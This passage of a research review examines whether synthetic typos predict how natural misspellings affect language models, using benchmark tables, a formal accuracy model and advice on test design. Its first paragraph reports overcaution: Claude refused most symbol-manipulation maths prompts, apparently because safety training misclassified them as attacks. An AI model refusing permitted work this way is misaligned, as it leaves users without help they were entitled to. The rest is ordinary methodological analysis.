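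*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) reports more favourable results. It tested models on mathematics problems altered in 13 ways, including changes to the wording, syntax and visual encoding of the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models lost far more. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, which the paper attributes to safety training that leads it to misclassify such text as an attack. The results suggest that the gap between open models and the strongest systems can be large, although the alterations aren't ordinary misspellings.

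*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) comes closer to a practical use, in which people ask a language model for legal help because they have no lawyer. It introduces typos into legal questions by dropping letters, swapping them, or replacing them with letters from neighbouring keys. Accuracy generally fell in the three models it tested, but by uneven amounts, and it did not always fall further as typos became more frequent. The paper calls for larger samples and more models. Even its mildest condition has a typo in every fourth word, which makes the questions harder to read than most that people would type.

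## Whether synthetic tests predict real errors

Researchers use synthetic misspellings more than any other kind, according to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, and they often assume the results predict what happens when people type. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, uses typos based on the QWERTY keyboard layout and calls their effect "the damage a deployed system actually receives". Checking such a claim requires giving the same model equal amounts of synthetic and natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk gave their translation systems both kinds, but in very different amounts.

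### One model, three sources of typos

Zhao and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters on three kinds of errors at equal rates, in English, German, French and Hindi. The errors came from MulTypo, the layout-blind generator described earlier, and WikiTypo, a list of word pairs from Wikipedia's edit histories. The table gives the mathematics score (MGSM) and the average over their other four tests.

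| Typo rate | Mathematics: layout-blind | Mathematics: Wikipedia | Mathematics: MulTypo | Other tests: layout-blind | Other tests: Wikipedia | Other tests: MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 36.1 | 41.5 |

MulTypo's effect lay between those of the other two sources in only two of the 15 combinations of test and typo rate, although Zhao and colleagues write that this was generally the case. In 12 combinations, the model scored highest with MulTypo's typos. The layout-blind score was closer than MulTypo's to the Wikipedia score in 11 of the 15, though Zhao and colleagues take the comparison as support for MulTypo's realism. MulTypo's typos were therefore not a better guide to the effect of Wikipedia errors, even though human raters had found them more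 natural.

WikiTypo is a doubtful standard, though. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built it by comparing versions of Wikipedia pages and keeping pairs of removed and added words that are one edit apart. They describe no check that the removed word was a misspelling, so the list could include factual corrections, such as "now" changed to "not". One of their German examples replaces "hören" ("hear") with "hörten" ("heard"). Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the list includes changes of meaning. Unlike MulTypo, it probably also lacks swapped letters, such as "recieve" for "receive", because a swap counts as two edits in the usual form of the distance measure used to build it.

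The gap in mathematics is much larger and probably has another cause. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, but the paper doesn't say whether the layout-blind generator does too. Suppose that each problem depends on one number and that the layout-blind generator corrupts it with a probability equal to the typo rate. The layout-blind scores would then be 90%, 60% and 30% of MulTypo's, or 48.4, 25.6 and 11.6. The actual scores were 46.9, 26.0 and 12.0.

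This calculation shows only that the exemption could explain the gap, because three figures can agree by chance and most problems contain several numbers. The Wikipedia scores fit this explanation less well, perhaps because changed meanings matter more there. Running all three sources with the same exemption would show whether it does explain the gap.

Numbers can't explain the whole difference, however. In a second comparison, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, typos that ignored keyboard layout also hurt reading comprehension significantly more than MulTypo's did, at every typo rate. The differences weren't significant for inference and general knowledge.

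### People retyping questions

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) collected natural errors by having three people retype 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages. The typists could see the original question but not their own typing, so they couldn't correct their slips. For the synthetic version, a program gave each word a 25% chance of having one letter replaced with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. *NoiseQA* then tested how well four models found the answers in the unaltered passages, using F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one.

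| Model | F1, correct questions | F1, synthetic typos | F1, retyped questions | Points lost per 1% of words altered: synthetic | Points lost per 1% of words altered: retyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 57.8 | 68.3 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 63.8 | 73.3 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 73.6 | 81.8 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The synthetic typos lowered F1 by 11.1 points on average and the natural ones by 2.4, but the synthetic test also had a higher word error rate (23.9% versus 7.4%). After correcting for this difference, as in the last two columns, a synthetic typo still did 1.2 to 2.2 times as much harm as a natural one, possibly because some natural typos hardly change the word, as in "WHat" for "What".

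The typists had seen the correct spelling, as in the large typing experiment described earlier, so few of these natural errors are likely to be cognitive. The errors also include slips that people usually notice and correct.

Ravichander and colleagues note that the synthetic and natural tests rank the four models in the same order, and suggest that synthetic errors can help developers choose a model. This agreement is weak evidence, because the scores on correct questions give almost the same order. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is stronger evidence, because they are only 0.2 points apart on correct questions, while RoBERTa scores clearly higher with either kind of error. On the other hand, BERT's score fell slightly less than BiDAF-ELMo's on synthetic typos but more on natural ones.

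Another test took questions containing commonly misspelled words and inserted the misspellings from Wikipedia, which lowered BERT's F1 by 6.1 points. The retyped questions lowered it by 2.8 points, but only 51.6% of them differed from the original, so the loss was about 5.5 points per altered question. For BERT, the injected errors therefore predicted the harm from real typing errors fairly closely, although the two tests used different questions.

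Injected errors did more harm in mathematics. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with WikiTypo errors, random punctuation and synthetic typos selected by a program to mislead a language model. WikiTypo errors lowered accuracy most, by about 8%, while the synthetic typos did only slightly more harm than the mildest punctuation, and the researchers conclude that human typos are especially disruptive.

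But the changes of meaning in WikiTypo could produce the same result. Each model answered every question 25 times, and the researchers took the most common answer. Voting raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%, but it didn't close the gap between correct and misspelled questions. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but if an altered word has turned the question into a different one, most of the answers will be wrong in the same way.

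### When the right answer stays the same

Let *x* be the text a writer intends and *y*(*x*) the right answer to it. An *error process* *K* gives the probability *K*(*x′* | *x*) that the intended text *x* comes out as *x′*, much as Brill and Moore's *P*(*s* | *w*) does for single words. If people intend *x* with probability *P*(*x*), the expected accuracy of a model *f* is

*A_K*(*f*) = Σ*ₓ* *P*(*x*) Σ*ₓ′* *K*(*x′* | *x*) **1**(*f*(*x′*) = *y*(*x*))

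where **1**(…) has the same meaning as in the formula for chosen errors. A synthetic test replaces the natural error process with a program's and keeps everything else the same. The test predicts how well a model will do in use if its accuracy is about the same under both processes. To choose between two models, a developer needs only a weaker agreement, in which the model that does better on synthetic errors also does better on natural ones.

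The formula assumes that the right answer doesn't change when the text is misspelled. Real-word errors can break this assumption. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 notices are meant to read "The shop is now open" and 1,000 "The shop is not open", and that people type "now" for "not" once in every 1,000 times. Then 9,001 notices read "now open" and only one of them is wrong, so the best policy is to believe any notice that says "now open", even though this gives the unintended answer for the misspelled one.

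If a program instead replaces every "not" with "now", the same policy gives the wrong answer for 1,000 notices. The text no longer contains the information needed for the right answer, so the lower score doesn't mean the reader copes badly with misspellings. Drawing errors from a list such as WikiTypo can create many such cases at high error rates.

### Three explanations of the evidence

Models may learn particular error patterns and little else. The best evidence is that training on one kind of noise often fails to help with other kinds of error, and that training on a list of natural misspellings helped little with misspellings held out from the list.

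Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, tested how well BERT learns a regular spelling change. They swapped voiced and voiceless consonants throughout a text, so that "boots" became "poodz", then trained BERT on the result and had it predict hidden words. For comparison, they ran the test with words replaced by their opposites. The table gives the share of hidden tokens that BERT predicted correctly.

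| Training sentences | Exchanged consonants | Words replaced with opposites |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 264 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 2,641 | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| 26,415 | 18.8% | 29.6% |

On ordinary text, BERT scored 58.8% without further training. A person could learn the consonant rule in a few minutes, but for a subword model it amounts to thousands of separate token changes. Srivastava and Chiang conclude that more data won't solve the problem for changes inside words. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three amounts of data and one run per condition. They also adjusted only a small part of the model, and BERT apparently had to produce the altered spelling, which is harder than understanding it.

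Alternatively, models may acquire a partial tolerance that carries over to similar errors. This would explain why Karpukhin and colleagues recovered up to half of the loss from natural errors by training on random ones, and why Náplava and colleagues recovered about half of the loss on sentences that Czech users typed.

*Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) shows that it matters how closely synthetic typos resemble real ones. It compares two otherwise identical spelling correctors, one trained on uniformly random typos and the other on typos that imitate people's errors in a search engine. On real search typos, the first scored 43.70 and the second 56.84. This comparison favours realistic errors, because the search logs supplied both the error patterns and the test. However, the paper reports that the patterns also carried over to misspellings from other sources.

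In NoiseQA, training BERT on questions with added errors raised its F1 on the retyped questions by at most 0.6 points. Training on speech recognition errors helped most, more than training on keyboard errors. This suggests that the model learned something other than specific typos, though the gain is very small.

Models may also cope better with some misspellings because they were trained on them. Web text contains many misspellings, so a large model's training data may include "definately" thousands of times. A test that uses this misspelling would then measure performance on familiar input, not out-of-distribution generalisation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such exposure is why models cope better with MulTypo's typos than with typos that ignore keyboard layout.

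Their own results also count against this idea. If familiarity mattered most, models should do best on errors that people have left on web pages, but the Gemma model did worse on Wikipedia errors than on MulTypo's typos in 13 of the 15 combinations. Changes of meaning may explain some of this difference.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues provide mixed evidence on whether training on more text makes models more robust. They tested nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest mT5 model was the most robust on average. They think this is mainly because mT5 trained on far more text than the others. But Falcon and BLOOM also trained on more text than the two BERT-like models, yet lost more accuracy than they did. More text in a language didn't help either. The largest mT5 model trained on nearly 40 times as much English as Turkish, but on the inference test it lost 5.3 points in English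 and 3.4 in Turkish, with about the same share of words altered. The English list may contain more harmful replacements.

These explanations can overlap, since a model might become tolerant through training on many misspellings. To separate them, researchers would have to count how often each test misspelling occurs in a model's training text, which is possible when the developers publish it. They could then compare "definately" with "definotely", which changes the same letter but is surely much rarer. A model that handles only the common form has learned that particular string, while one that handles both equally well has a more general tolerance.

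An experiment that needs more compute would be to train two models from scratch on the same text, with the misspellings corrected in one copy. If familiarity is the cause, the model trained on the corrected copy should do much worse on natural errors. Srivastava and Chiang chose BERT partly because, with larger models, it is often unclear whether success comes from adaptation or from earlier exposure.

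### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

A model can do well on misspelled text just because it is good at the task. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called *effective robustness*:

*ρ*(*f*) = acc_shifted(*f*) − *β*(acc_clean(*f*))

Here acc_clean is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, and acc_shifted is its accuracy on the changed test. The function *β* gives the shifted accuracy expected from a given clean accuracy, and the paper fits it to models without special robustness training.

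The NoiseQA scores give a small example, with F1 instead of accuracy. A straight line fitted to the other three models' scores predicts that RoBERTa will score 73.6 on synthetic typos and 81.8 on retyped questions. It scored 77.0 and 83.4, so its effective robustness was 3.3 points on synthetic typos and 1.6 on natural ones. RoBERTa appears unusually robust on both tests, though three models are far too few to fit a reliable line.

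A method can also raise effective robustness by lowering clean accuracy while leaving shifted accuracy unchanged. The paper therefore adds *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, and calls a method useful only if both measures are positive. Few of the 204 image classifiers in its collection met this standard, and none did well on both measures.

The paper is best known for finding that robustness to artificial changes in images, such as blur, often doesn't carry over to natural changes, such as photographs from a new source. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disagreed the same year in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reporting that larger models and artificially altered training images could help with natural changes.

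Results from synthetic tests should carry over to real errors better in text than in images, because a program and a person can both produce exactly "teh", whereas an artificially blurred photograph differs from any picture in a new collection. But a standard model for *β* is harder to define for text, because large language models have all trained on unknown numbers of misspellings.

### Designing a sound test

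Ravichander and colleagues advise researchers to collect natural errors whenever they can. They could start with sentences that people misspelled in ordinary use, paired with corrected versions, like the Czech sentences that Náplava and colleagues took from reverso.net. A program could then put synthetic errors into the words that the writer misspelled. If someone wrote "I definately need a reciept", the synthetic version might be "I definitrly need a recript". The model would receive the corrected, natural and synthetic versions of each sentence. Neither the number of misspelled words nor their importance could then explain a difference between the natural and synthetic scores.

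A test on real misspellings needs a lot of text. If 2% of words are misspelled, only about 18% of ten-word questions contain an error, so finding 1,000 such questions takes roughly 5,500 questions.

For a model trained with noise, the researchers should also hold out whole error processes, for instance by training on random edits and testing on errors from keystroke logs. They should split the data by correct word, so that a model trained on one misspelling of "receipt" isn't tested on another, and by writer, so that one person's habitual misspellings don't appear in both the training and test data.

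Karpukhin and colleagues used natural errors only for testing, partly because spelling mistakes vary between groups of people and over time. Separate scores for several groups of writers would therefore be more useful than a single average. Real-word errors and altered numbers also need separate scores, after human readers have checked whether they can still tell what the writer meant.

Natural errors also occur together with other unusual features of a text. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used a program to rewrite prompts in the style of beginners in English, and added MulTypo's typos. They measured the interaction as

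*δ* = (*D*_style + *D*_typos) − *D*_both

where each *D* is the drop in score from correct standard English. On school mathematics, *δ* averaged almost exactly zero, so the separate drops added up to the combined one. On a test of conversation, it averaged −0.21 for ChatGPT-5.2 and −0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from scores of 4.4 and 4.1 on correct English. For these models, beginners' English and typos did more harm together than the separate tests would predict. The researchers generated both the style and the typos, so the size of the effect for real learners is still unknown.

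Finally, the test should include many models with similar scores on correct text. Four models, as in NoiseQA, are too few to show whether the drop in score on synthetic errors predicts the drop on natural errors better than the score on correct text does.
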